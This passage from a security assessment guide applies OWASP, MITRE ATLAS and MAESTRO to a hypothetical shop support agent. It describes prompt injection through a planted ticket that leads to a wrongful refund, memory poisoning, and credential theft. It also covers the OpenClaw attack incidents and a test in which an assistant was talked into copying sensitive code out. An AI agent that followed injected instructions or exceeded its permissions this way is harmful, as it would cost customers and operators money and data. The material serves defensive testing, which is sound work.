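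A sensible fix would be to add a rule to the payment software that allows refunds only for an order belonging to the customer in the conversation. The tester would then repeat the 200 runs and add new wordings, though a clean retest would not prove that the true rate is zero.

### Planning attacks that no test case describes

A fixed test case finds only the kind of attack its author had in mind, and red teaming is meant to search more widely. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (version 1.0, January 2025) divides the work into four parts: model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. For the planted ticket, a team might proceed as follows.

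1. It tests whether the model, on its own, tends to obey instructions inside documents.
2. It tests whether the shop's prompts, filters and permissions stop the resulting refund.
3. It looks for other ways into the ticket store or the payment credentials.
4. It watches the whole system in use, where staff, customers and other software can change the outcome.

The harms covered by OWASP (2025) include toxic outputs, model extraction, bias and hallucination, as well as prompt injection. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, testers following the guide should take the position of the affected user as well as the attacker. In the shop, they would also record what happened to the innocent customer, whose question about the parcel may have gone unanswered while the agent paid someone else.

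OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page now lists a GenAI Red Teaming Manual, version 1.0, alongside the 2025 guide. The manual has an eight-phase method. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the first phase is planning and scoping, in which the team sets its objectives and assembles people with the right mix of skills. The manual is probably the better starting point for an assessor who wants a procedure. The 2025 guide is still useful for deciding what a red-teaming exercise should cover, although it predates the Agentic Top 10 by almost a year.

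Coverage is easy to exaggerate in a red-team report. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, from a sister project, advises testers to define minimum coverage before they start by specifying which layers they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. It also advises them to report every untested category of threat, because a gap in coverage is itself a finding. If the shop's assessor had no time to test images, the report would list them as untested, so the shop's managers could not assume the system had passed that test.

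The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing for failures that can happen without an attacker, such as an overfull context, a tool error or a half-finished task. For example, the payment service might time out after paying a refund, and the agent might then pay it again. The Exchange advises combining these tests with conventional ones, since an MCP server may have ordinary web flaws such as SQL injection. An attacker who cannot persuade the shop's agent to reveal an address might use such a flaw to take it from the courier's connector. For structured attack exercises against agents, the project refers readers to a separate guide it wrote with the Cloud Security Alliance. OWASP describes that guide as covering 12 categories of threat, with test requirements and reporting templates.

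### Checking controls with the AI Security Verification Standard

Attack tests are expensive, and many weaknesses are visible without them. For example, an assessor can check the shop's records to see whether it has ever changed the agent's password to the payment system. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is OWASP's catalogue for this kind of check. OWASP gives 1.0 as the latest stable version, with 191 requirements in 12 chapters on topics including input validation, vector databases, agents and MCP. It has begun work on version 1.01. OWASP says each requirement must be objectively checkable by testing, inspection or audit.

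Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for high-assurance settings, such as critical infrastructure, that need to withstand sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. The shop's agent belongs at Level 2 because it serves customers, reads personal data and moves money.

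A sample requirement, v1.0-C9.4.3, reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." To check it, an assessor could ask for the schedule and compare it with the dates on which the shop last replaced the agent's passwords and keys. The requirement sets no maximum interval, so a shop that replaced its keys every five years could arguably pass. A useful record would state the interval as well as the verdict. A companion wiki lists the threat each requirement addresses, steps for checking the requirement and known gaps. As with the Top 10 codes, a report should keep the version number in the requirement's code.

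The shop could pass v1.0-C9.4.3 and still fail the planted-ticket test, because the agent would make the wrong payment with a valid, recently changed key. The agent might also resist all 200 attacks while its key sat unchanged for years in a file that former employees could read. An assessment of an agent that handles money therefore needs evidence from both checks.

OWASP states that AISVS does not define a risk assessment method. If the shop fails 12 requirements and three attack tests, the standard gives no order for fixing them.

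### How AIVSS calculates a severity score

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is OWASP's method for rating individual findings on agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Spektion, a security vendor, describes the system as early-stage and reports that version 0.8 was still current in mid-2026. OWASP published it jointly with AIUC.

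AIVSS extends the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. OWASP requires CVSS version 4.0, which scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. This suits agents because a compromised agent can often reach many other systems through its tools.

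OWASP's reason for extending CVSS is that the same flaw can do more harm in an agent. A database flaw in a passive reporting tool may expose some records. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and send email, the flaw could lead to the agent mailing the records to a competitor. AIVSS represents this by adding an uplift to the CVSS score and then allowing for the defences in place:

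Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first term is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10. The assessor scores each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the agent's abilities fill.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, because a demonstration of prompt injection is often plain text that anyone can reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. It stays at 1.00 unless the assessor can show that the defences work.

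In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the RAG document database behind a company's public-relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The CVSS score is only 5.8, partly because the attack is complex and requires inside access. The table gives OWASP's factor scores for this case.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without a person's approval | 1.0 |
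| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its environment drive its decisions | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak safeguards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory lasts across sessions | 1.0 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles as it runs | 0.0 |
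| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or run code it generates | 1.0 |
| **Sum** | | **7.5** |

The CVSS score of 5.8 is 4.2 points below the maximum of 10, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06. With no credit for defences, the final score is 5.8 + 3.06 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9. This moves the finding from Medium (4.0 to 6.9) to High (7.0 to 8.9), just below Critical (9.0 and above).

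When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. The shop could not copy the 8.9 for its planted ticket, because anyone can open a ticket there and the CVSS score would have to reflect that. It would also have to file the finding under one of AIVSS's own ten risk categories, which are ordered differently from the Agentic Top 10. The closest match to ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) comes tenth in AIVSS.

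### Where the scorer's judgement enters

AIVSS scores are less exact than their decimals suggest. OWASP warns against averaging scores or ranking findings within the same band, and says they depend on the assessor's qualitative judgements. Yet the formula treats every half-point on every factor as an equal step, which is the assumption the warning is meant to guard against. For instance, giving an agent memory within a session adds as much to the score as moving it from read-only tools to limited write access.

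Scorers can also disagree about how to apply the factor definitions. In the poisoned-store example, OWASP gives a full point for self-modification because the agent changes its own context through retrieval. Under the published definitions, a strict scorer could give zero, since retrieving a document does not alter the agent's tools, control flow or code. The final score would then be 8.4, which is still High.

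In other cases, a smaller disagreement can change the band. In another OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal over several conversations. This scenario has a CVSS score of 2.1, a factor sum of 6.5 and a final score of 7.1, which is High. If a scorer takes half a point off any one factor, the final score falls to 6.7, which is Medium.

OWASP also leaves unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the finding. The definitions cover what the agent can do, but OWASP's examples often score only what matters in the particular attack. In the example of a malicious software library, Language scores zero because the attack happens in code, whatever role language plays in the agent's normal work. The choice has a large effect on ranking. If a team scores the factors once per agent and applies the same multipliers to every finding, AIVSS ranks that agent's findings in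 the same order as CVSS, apart from ties created by rounding. The new score would then help the team compare agents but not decide what to repair first within one agent.

Scores also tend to bunch near the top. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multipliers, a flaw with a CVSS score close to zero still scores about 7.3. All ten of OWASP's worked examples are rated High or Critical. Seven are Critical, compared with three when rated on CVSS alone. A team that followed the advice not to rank within a band would give all seven the same top priority.

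The scorer's judgement of mitigation affects the score most. A finding with strong defences cannot score above 6.7, which is Medium, and one with partial defences cannot score above 8.3. If the scorer credited strong defences in the poisoned-store example, the score would fall from 8.9 to 5.9. Strong defences could reduce a flaw rated 9.4 on CVSS to Medium, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. Defences qualify for the 0.67 value only if they are validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions, so the scorer should attach test results, such as the shop's retest after its repair. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from users.

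There is little evidence on whether scorers agree. OWASP's version 0.8 document reports no trial in which people independently scored the same findings. It does report a December 2025 survey in which contributors ranked the ten core risks by severity, and the risks' average scores differed by at most 31% of the scale. That doesn't measure agreement between scorers, because averages can be close when experts agree that all the risks are serious or when their disagreements cancel out. The survey ranking also differs from the document's own list, which is supposed to run from most to least severe. Contributors placed goal manipulation among the top three risks and cascading failures near the bottom, but the list puts goal manipulation tenth and cascading failures third.

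A company could check this with little effort by having two people score the same ten findings separately and compare the bands. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it seems safest to use AIVSS to structure a discussion of severity and to record the inputs with every score. OWASP is also developing a companion method that uses decision trees to set priorities, which may suit small teams better.

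### The Agent Control Standard

On 2 September 2026 OWASP announced that its GenAI Security Project had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard specifies runtime enforcement, which means applying controls while an agent is working. In the shop, such a control would stop a refund on a stranger's order before the request reached the payment service. The standard is not a method of assessment, so the shop's assessor would still have to run the planted-ticket test with the control switched on to find out whether it works.

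## MITRE ATLAS: building attack paths from recorded techniques

The planted-ticket attack on the shop takes several steps, from hiding the instruction in a ticket to collecting the refund. In OWASP, the whole attack would fall under one or two risk categories. ATLAS has separate entries for most of the steps, so an assessor can write the attack out as a path and look for the best place to stop it.

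### Tactics, techniques and case studies

In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage, such as Initial Access (getting in) or Exfiltration (getting stolen data out). A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique. For example, LLM Prompt Injection is a technique with direct, indirect and triggered sub-techniques. In the triggered form, the injected text takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the system. MITRE arranges the techniques in a matrix with one column for each tactic. It also publishes mitigations, which are measures against particular techniques, and case studies, which break individual attacks down into the techniques involved.

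CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, describes a 2020 case in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that automatically allocated cloud resources. The testers queried the model often enough to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. In ATLAS, querying the model falls under the tactic AI Model Access, building and probing the copy under AI Attack Staging, and the wrongful approvals under Impact.

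ATLAS shares 14 of its 16 tactics with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional networks. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, lists an ATT&CK reference for each of them. The two tactics without one are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The overlap is useful because an attack on an AI system often begins with a stolen password or a phishing email, and a team can describe that part with ATT&CK and the rest with ATLAS.

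The two catalogues don't always change together, though. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into two in April 2026, but ATLAS still had it as one in July. ATLAS also lacks ATT&CK's lists of attacker groups, malicious software and campaigns. It has case studies instead, only some of which identify a group, according to Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025). So the shop's assessor can't look up in ATLAS which criminals target retailers' agents.

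### One technique record

The table shows every field of the record for AML.T0000, an attacker's research before an attack.

| Field | Entry | Use in an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ID | AML.T0000 | The code to cite in a report |
| Name | Search Open Technical Databases | A label that other teams will recognise |
| Description | Attackers may read public research and technical documents to learn how and where an organisation uses AI | Deciding whether the technique applies |
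| Platforms | Enterprise | Filtering by kind of system; other values are Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI |
| ATT&CK reference | T1596 | Connecting the finding to conventional security records |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | Judging the strength of the evidence |
| References | None | Finding the sources, where MITRE gives any |
| Created | 13 May 2021 | Spotting entries added since the last assessment |
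| Modified | 27 May 2026 | Spotting entries changed since then |
| UUID | A long identifier beginning c02f812d | Letting software track the record |
| Object type | Technique | Separating techniques from tactics and mitigations |

One of the shop's engineers might have published a blog post explaining how the agent searches old tickets. An attacker who read it would know to plant an instruction in a ticket. The sub-technique AML.T0000.002, Technical Blogs, covers this case. MITRE cites no source in the AML.T0000 record, so an assessor has to look in the case studies for the evidence behind "Demonstrated".

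The file lists the links between records separately. Some links connect a technique to each tactic it can serve, and others connect a sub-technique to its parent. AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to use one of its tools, has links to Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. Such a tool call can run an attacker's command, use permissions the attacker lacks, or reach another system.

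### Maturity as a measure of evidence

MITRE introduced the maturity field in data version 5.0.0. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for that version, define three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

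One way to apply these levels to a whole attack path is to grade it by its least mature step. A path with two Realized steps and one Feasible step would count as Feasible, because nobody has shown the Feasible step working outside a laboratory. Even this grade may be too high, since the evidence for each step may come from a different attack on a different system, and so even a path made up entirely of Realized steps may never have occurred as a whole.

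The grade works best for ordering paths that would do similar damage. If two paths would each cost the shop about £10,000, it makes sense to test the better-evidenced one first. The grade is a poor reason to postpone testing a Feasible path that could expose every customer's address.

Assessors should also take the maturity grade from the most specific record that fits. Search Open Technical Databases is graded Demonstrated, but its sub-technique Technical Blogs is only Feasible. Some attacker has very likely read a target's blog, but doing so leaves little trace, so there is seldom an incident report to cite. Maturity therefore measures how well people have documented a technique. This is related to how often attackers use it, but the two can differ greatly for techniques that leave little trace.

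### A catalogue that changes every month

MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). The figures for version 5.0.0 come from MITRE's release notes, and those for version 5.1.0 come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. The May 2026 figures come from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
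|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 70 | 57 |

The number of techniques grew by 36 in the first four years and by 35 in the eight months to May 2026. MITRE was also widening its coverage of agents and taking more contributions from industry, so this growth is not good evidence that attacks multiplied at the same rate. The tactic added in November 2025 was Lateral Movement, which covers how an attacker moves from one system to another. MITRE notes in its description that agents may be valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

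Zenity, an agent security company, helped MITRE add the first group of agent techniques in autumn 2025. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques together. Vectra AI describes them as 14 techniques, but MITRE's release notes list only seven new top-level agent techniques. These seven cover poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration, discovering its configuration, taking credentials from its configuration, harvesting credentials from a RAG store, collecting data from AI services, and sending data out through an agent's tools. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name is broader and fits attacks in which the tool itself isn't compromised.

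Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. The July release keeps the 16 tactics and appears to keep the 101 techniques, but MITRE revised at least five mitigations on 31 July. The release file's header still gives 27 May as its last modification date, so an assessment report should cite the release number (2026.07) instead of the date. A team that reassesses its agent every quarter can start with the techniques created since its last review. Modification dates are less useful because many unrelated records share the date 27 May 2026, probably after a bulk edit.

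### From the catalogue to attack paths

MITRE supplies the ATLAS entries but largely leaves users to decide how to build attack paths from them. One workable procedure is to list the assets and entry points, select the techniques that apply, chain them into paths, find the steps that several paths share, and attach tests, detections and mitigations.

The list of assets and entry points has to come from outside ATLAS. *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft from the maintainers of the open-source agent OpenClaw, shows one way to produce it. The draft combines ATLAS with diagrams of how data moves through the system, and begins with a table of what is in scope, including the agent, the gateway that handles logins, the connected chat services and the marketplace for add-ons. In the shop, the assets would include the refund money, the customer records and the key to the payment service. An attacker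 could send text through the chat window, emails, old tickets or the courier's replies, and might also find the agent's administration page.

CyberDefenders suggests selecting techniques by going through the matrix one tactic at a time and asking what an attacker could do with the access the system exposes. An exercise from BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, looked at which tactics apply to an assistant that reads outside content and acts on it, and singled out Initial Access, Execution and Exfiltration. It placed indirect prompt injection under Initial Access, but the July data file links it only to Execution. The choice is understandable, because MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes injection as a possible way in. Assessors can search the catalogue by keyword as well as by column, so that they don't miss a technique because of where MITRE has filed it. They should also write down why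 they excluded a technique, so that someone can revisit the decision when the shop adds a tool.

The techniques can then form paths. The five below are hypothetical.

| Path | Techniques in order | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Indirect prompt injection through a resolved ticket, then AI Agent Tool Invocation | A refund on the attacker's order, 5512 |
| Receipt | Indirect prompt injection through an emailed PDF, then Data from AI Services, then Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The customer list goes to an outside address |
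| Memory | Direct prompt injection in the chat, then AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory, then AI Agent Tool Invocation | Repeated refunds on a fraudster's own orders, without evidence |
| Courier | AI Supply Chain Compromise of the courier's MCP server, then indirect prompt injection, then AI Agent Tool Invocation | Refunds on orders that nobody asked about |
| Key | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, read through an exposed administration page | The attacker uses the payment service directly |

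Four of the five paths depend on prompt injection, after which the agent calls a tool. No filter reliably stops injection, so the tool call is the better place for a control. The Key path involves neither step, so it would stay open even if the shop stopped every prompt injection.

The shop needs four controls for the five paths, not just one on tool calls and one on the payment key, because paths that share a technique don't always share a weakness that one control could fix. The earlier repair, which allows refunds only on an order belonging to the customer in the conversation, breaks the Ticket and Courier paths. In the Memory path, the fraudster owns the orders, so the payment software would also have to require evidence of a lost or returned parcel. The Receipt path uses the email tool and needs a limit on who can receive customer data. A step that many paths share is a good candidate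 for a control, but the assessor still has to check each path against the specific control.

For each step that matters, the assessor then adds a test, a way to detect the attack and a mitigation. The 200 runs with planted tickets already test the Ticket path. For detection, MITRE's mitigation AI Telemetry Logging calls for records of an agent's intermediate steps, data access and tool use. The shop could log each refund alongside the customer in the conversation and raise an alert when the two don't match. CyberDefenders reports that most teams have blind spots here because they don't audit prompts and tool calls.

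MITRE's closest mitigation for the Ticket path is Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data. MITRE recommends considering whether to block automatic tool use, or require a user's confirmation, once untrusted text enters the model's context. Customers' messages are untrusted, so the shop would have to apply this to nearly every conversation and would lose much of the agent's benefit. MITRE acknowledges the burden of human approval and suggests matching the level of approval to the consequences of the action. A sensible compromise would be to use fixed checks in the payment software for small refunds and have a person approve large ones.

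A control at the right point on the attack path can still fail if its details are wrong. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes how the security company Mandiant tested an internal assistant that managed code. The testers told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub account that they controlled. The assistant was able to copy sensitive code to that account because GitHub was an approved domain. The shop's limit on email should therefore check the individual recipient as well as the domain.

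Tools exist for some of this work. MITRE's GitHub repositories include a web application for annotating the ATLAS matrix, so a team can mark which techniques it has tested. Cunningham and Dotter describe code for emulating attacks that lets a tester swap in different models. MITRE plans to connect this code to Caldera, its platform for automated attack exercises. Defensive guidance is less complete. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, connects attacks to defences through artifacts such as files and messages, but MITRE's *Indirect*, the D3FEND page for indirect prompt injection, doesn't define any artifacts yet.

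### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE applied a similar analysis to real software, OpenClaw. OpenClaw connects to services such as WhatsApp and Slack and can act on a user's computer without continuous supervision. Developers extend it with downloadable packages called skills. MITRE (2026) investigated four incidents and published its report on 9 February, six days after the last one.

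| Date and case study | How the attack worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January, AML.CS0048 | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, read credentials from the configuration file and used the chat to run skills | Full control inside the agent's container |
| 26 January, AML.CS0049 | Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill on a public registry and used flaws in the registry to make it look trustworthy | Code execution on a user's system |
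| 1 February, AML.CS0050 | A user clicked a link, and the malicious page used the browser to reach OpenClaw's local gateway and change its settings | Commands on the host machine, outside the sandbox |
| 3 February, AML.CS0051 | Researchers at the company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page, disguised as OpenClaw's own control markers | Lasting instructions in future system prompts, and remote control of the agent |

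MITRE's analysts translated the steps of each incident into ATLAS techniques and combined them in one graph. They then looked for techniques that recurred, and found that the common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these chokepoints that adversaries rely on.

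These techniques are better described as frequent steps than as "chokepoints", because a chokepoint is a place that every route has to pass. Prompts or injected instructions feature in three of the four incidents as MITRE summarises them, but the attack of 1 February got in through an ordinary web vulnerability, CVE-2026-25253, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped it. With only four incidents, how frequent these steps appear could also change quickly.

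Security researchers carried out all four attacks, so the sample also reflects what they chose to look for. The findings are still relevant in practice. According to Help Net Security, VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found malicious OpenClaw skills in February that posed as legitimate automation packages and carried backdoors and password-stealing software. The poisoned-skill demonstration therefore preceded a real threat by a few weeks at most. MITRE's report grades supply-chain compromise of AI software as Realized.

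In the report, MITRE says it discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, but also that attackers or researchers had already demonstrated or realised all the techniques elsewhere. "New" probably means new to ATLAS, since the report's table includes familiar methods such as malicious links and escape from a sandbox. The report grades the maturity of prompt injection as Demonstrated, whereas PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS records, lists it as Realized. MITRE may have graded only the evidence on OpenClaw, or raised the grade later. An assessor should therefore copy grades from a numbered release of the catalogue.

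The most useful lesson for the shop is probably to separate reading emails from deciding refunds. MITRE points out that in OpenClaw a single agent reads untrusted input and carries out high-privilege actions, using the same memory for both. The shop could have one component read each email and summarise the claim in a fixed format, and a second component, with no access to the email, decide on the refund. An attacker could still falsify the summary, but the second component would never receive the attacker's instruction in its original words.

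### Gaps in the coverage of agents

MITRE's table for OpenClaw shows gaps in its coverage of agents as of February 2026. Of the 14 techniques listed, three have "Still Under Investigation" in the mitigation column: malicious links, escape from the agent's container to the host, and changes to the agent's configuration. The last has no listed mitigation even though it is one of the recurring techniques that MITRE recommended as priorities.

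The July release goes some way towards filling these gaps.

| Weakness in February 2026 | Position in release 2026.07 |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and skill output in one memory, with no record of trust | Largely addressed: Memory Hardening now covers recording the source of each update, keeping known good versions and rolling back suspicious records |
| No mitigation for escape to the host | Partly addressed: Segmentation of AI Agent Components covers sandboxing, limits on network access and a clean container for each run |
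| No mitigation for changes to the agent's configuration | Apparently still open: none of the agent mitigations from AML.M0026 to AML.M0033 is specifically about protecting the configuration |

Memory Hardening existed before the OpenClaw report, but MITRE revised it on 31 July and now also points readers to open-source tools. If the shop recorded the source of each memory, staff could find and delete every note from a suspicious conversation. The shop can protect the agent's configuration with conventional security, by storing the settings where the agent has no permission to write and raising an alert if they change. The attack of 1 February disabled user confirmation by changing settings, so an approval rule for large refunds depends on protecting the file that contains it.

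### Evidence without likelihood or a pass mark

ATLAS records attacks that someone has carried out or shown to work, so new kinds of attack are missing until a researcher or victim describes them. Monthly releases shorten this delay. Every tactic also involves an adversary, so accidental failures are out of scope. Help Net Security reported one such failure, in which an accounting agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

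In the OpenClaw report, MITRE uses maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. This is reasonable for a quick first ranking, but a Realized grade shows only that at least one real attack has used the technique. To estimate how often the planted-ticket attack happens, an assessor would need to know how many companies run agents that search old tickets, how many attackers have tried the attack and how many succeeded. The 57 case studies in the May release don't provide these numbers either, because they cover notable attacks and don't count the systems that went unharmed.

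ATLAS also has no pass mark. A team might decide that 50 techniques apply to its agent, put controls on 45 of them and report 90% coverage. That figure would be misleading if the other five formed a complete path to the payment service. Like a tick against an OWASP entry, it also wouldn't show how thoroughly the team had dealt with each technique. The shop would learn more by counting how many of its five attack paths remain open after testing and noting the harm each could cause.

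## MAESTRO: threat modelling an agent system layer by layer

MAESTRO starts from the layers of the system, whereas an ATLAS attack path is built from techniques already recorded. MAESTRO can therefore uncover a weakness specific to one company, but its results depend heavily on who does the analysis.

### The seven layers of February 2025

Huang numbers the layers from the model upwards. The last column of the table applies them to the shop's support agent.

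| Layer | What belongs in it | Typical threat | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The core model on which developers build the agent | A hidden trigger makes the model behave maliciously | The language model |
| 2. Data Operations | Databases, vector stores and RAG pipelines | An attacker gets malicious material into the RAG pipeline | The returns policy, old tickets and saved notes |
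| 3. Agent Frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | An attacker tampers with a software library | The code that turns model output into tool calls |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The cloud or local machines that run the agent | Malicious code in a container image infects the live system | The server and its stored payment key |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Tools that track performance and detect anomalies | False monitoring data hides an incident | Refund logs and alerts |
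| 6. Security and Compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI security agent | Permissions and refund limits |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users | Someone manipulates an agent into misusing a tool | The chat window, payment service and courier |

The safest source for this list is the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), which published it, because some secondary versions are wrong. For instance, ai-blackteam's *CSA MAESTRO* lists Layer 4 as "Tool Integration", a layer that Huang's version doesn't have.

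In the original MAESTRO, Huang describes Layer 6 as a vertical layer that covers security controls throughout the system, but all seven threats he lists there concern AI agents that work as security tools. The shop has no security agents, so an assessor who followed the list literally would find nothing to examine, although the shop agent's permission to pay refunds is probably the most important control in the system. *01 layers*, part of a community playbook for MAESTRO, has a more useful interpretation that includes access controls, stored secrets and identity management. One of its key questions is whether a user's authorisation carries through the agent to the systems behind it. In the shop, this means checking whether the payment service receives the identity of the customer a refund request concerns.

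### The six steps

To **decompose the system**, the assessor sorts its components by layer and writes down the agent's capabilities, its goals and what it interacts with. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) does this for a web-browsing agent, matching its main parts to layers before looking for threats.

One component can belong to several layers. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) applied MAESTRO to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets agents buy things on people's behalf. They assigned the shopping agent to six of the seven layers. They also found that the threats depended on how a company deploys the protocol, so they analysed five architectures separately. In one of these, the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent share an MCP server, so an attacker who controls the server can influence both sides of a sale. A list of components would not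 show this risk, so the decomposition should also record which components share a server, memory or a password.

**Assessors look for threats within each layer.** Huang lists 50 threats, 13 of them in Layer 7, and tells assessors to adapt the list to their own system. Many will not apply. For example, the shop doesn't offer its agent through a marketplace, so it can exclude false ratings and manipulated agent prices, noting the reason.

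Prompt injection does not appear by name in any of the seven layer lists. Huang mentions it later, in one of eight example agent architectures, as a threat to chatbots with few constraints. An assessor who worked only from the layer lists could miss the best-known attack on language models, and should check the results against OWASP's lists.

The assessor looks for threats that cross layers by asking what a weakness in one layer could do to the others. Huang lists five general types, including supply-chain attacks, lateral movement and data leakage.

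**Rate likelihood and impact.** Huang tells assessors to use "the risk measurement and risk matrix" but supplies neither, so each team has to choose its own. One option is AIVSS, the scoring system described earlier, because OWASP includes an appendix that maps MAESTRO's layers to the AIVSS core risks. Aviv and colleagues used AIVSS version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the sum of the agent factors. For the threat of poisoned context before a payment, the CVSS score is 8.3 and the factor sum is 6.5, which gives (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, or High. The version 0.8 formula would give 9.4, or Critical, for the same inputs, so two teams using different versions could rate the same threat differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

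**Plan mitigations.** Huang suggests general mitigations, such as several layers of defence, secure communication between layers and adversarial training (training the model on hostile inputs). The assessor has to turn these into specific measures. It helps to ask whether the attacker's text can influence each measure. It can influence an instruction in the shop's prompt, but not a fixed rule in the payment software.

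**Implement and monitor.** The assessor updates the threat model as the system changes. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) calls outdated threat models "the real enemy", because developers keep adding tools, rewriting prompts and connecting new forms of memory. It describes TITO, an open-source scanner that checks each proposed change to an agent's code and reports only the threats that the change introduces. TITO covers only Layers 1 to 3, so it could miss a change to the shop's cloud permissions or refund alerts.

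### A poisoned document traced through the layers

The planted ticket from the earlier tests, with its hidden instruction to refund order 5512, illustrates the cross-layer step. The attack might move through MAESTRO's layers as follows.

| Stage | Layer | What happens | What would stop or expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The attacker submits the ticket through the public support form | Little, since the shop has to accept complaints |
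| 2 | 2 | The shop stores the resolved ticket without recording that an outsider wrote the text | A source label, or a rule that only staff summaries enter the store |
| 3 | 2 | A search for late parcels returns the ticket | A search limited to approved answers |
| 4 | 1 | The model follows the instruction and requests a refund on order 5512 | Training and filters, some of the time |
| 5 | 3 | The framework finds the request correctly formatted and calls the refund tool | A comparison of the order with the customer in the conversation |
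| 6 | 6 | The payment service accepts the request because the agent may refund any order | Permission limited to the current customer's orders |
| 7 | 5 | The log records an ordinary authorised refund and nobody receives an alert | An alert when the customer and the order don't match |

Separate reviews of each part could easily miss this. The data team stored a genuine ticket, the framework passed on a valid request, and the payment service checked a valid key. The loss occurs because the payment service relies on the agent to choose the right order, and the agent relies on a document that anyone can write.

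The ATLAS path for this attack has only two steps. The layered trace adds the conditions that allowed them to succeed, and the shop can assign each repair to the team responsible for its layer.

The ticket could also do lasting damage. If the shop later fine-tuned a model on its resolved tickets, the instruction could affect the model itself, and deleting the ticket would not undo that. Similarly, in Huang's own example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (Layer 4), plants data in the agent's store (Layer 2), and corrupts the model at its next update (Layer 1).

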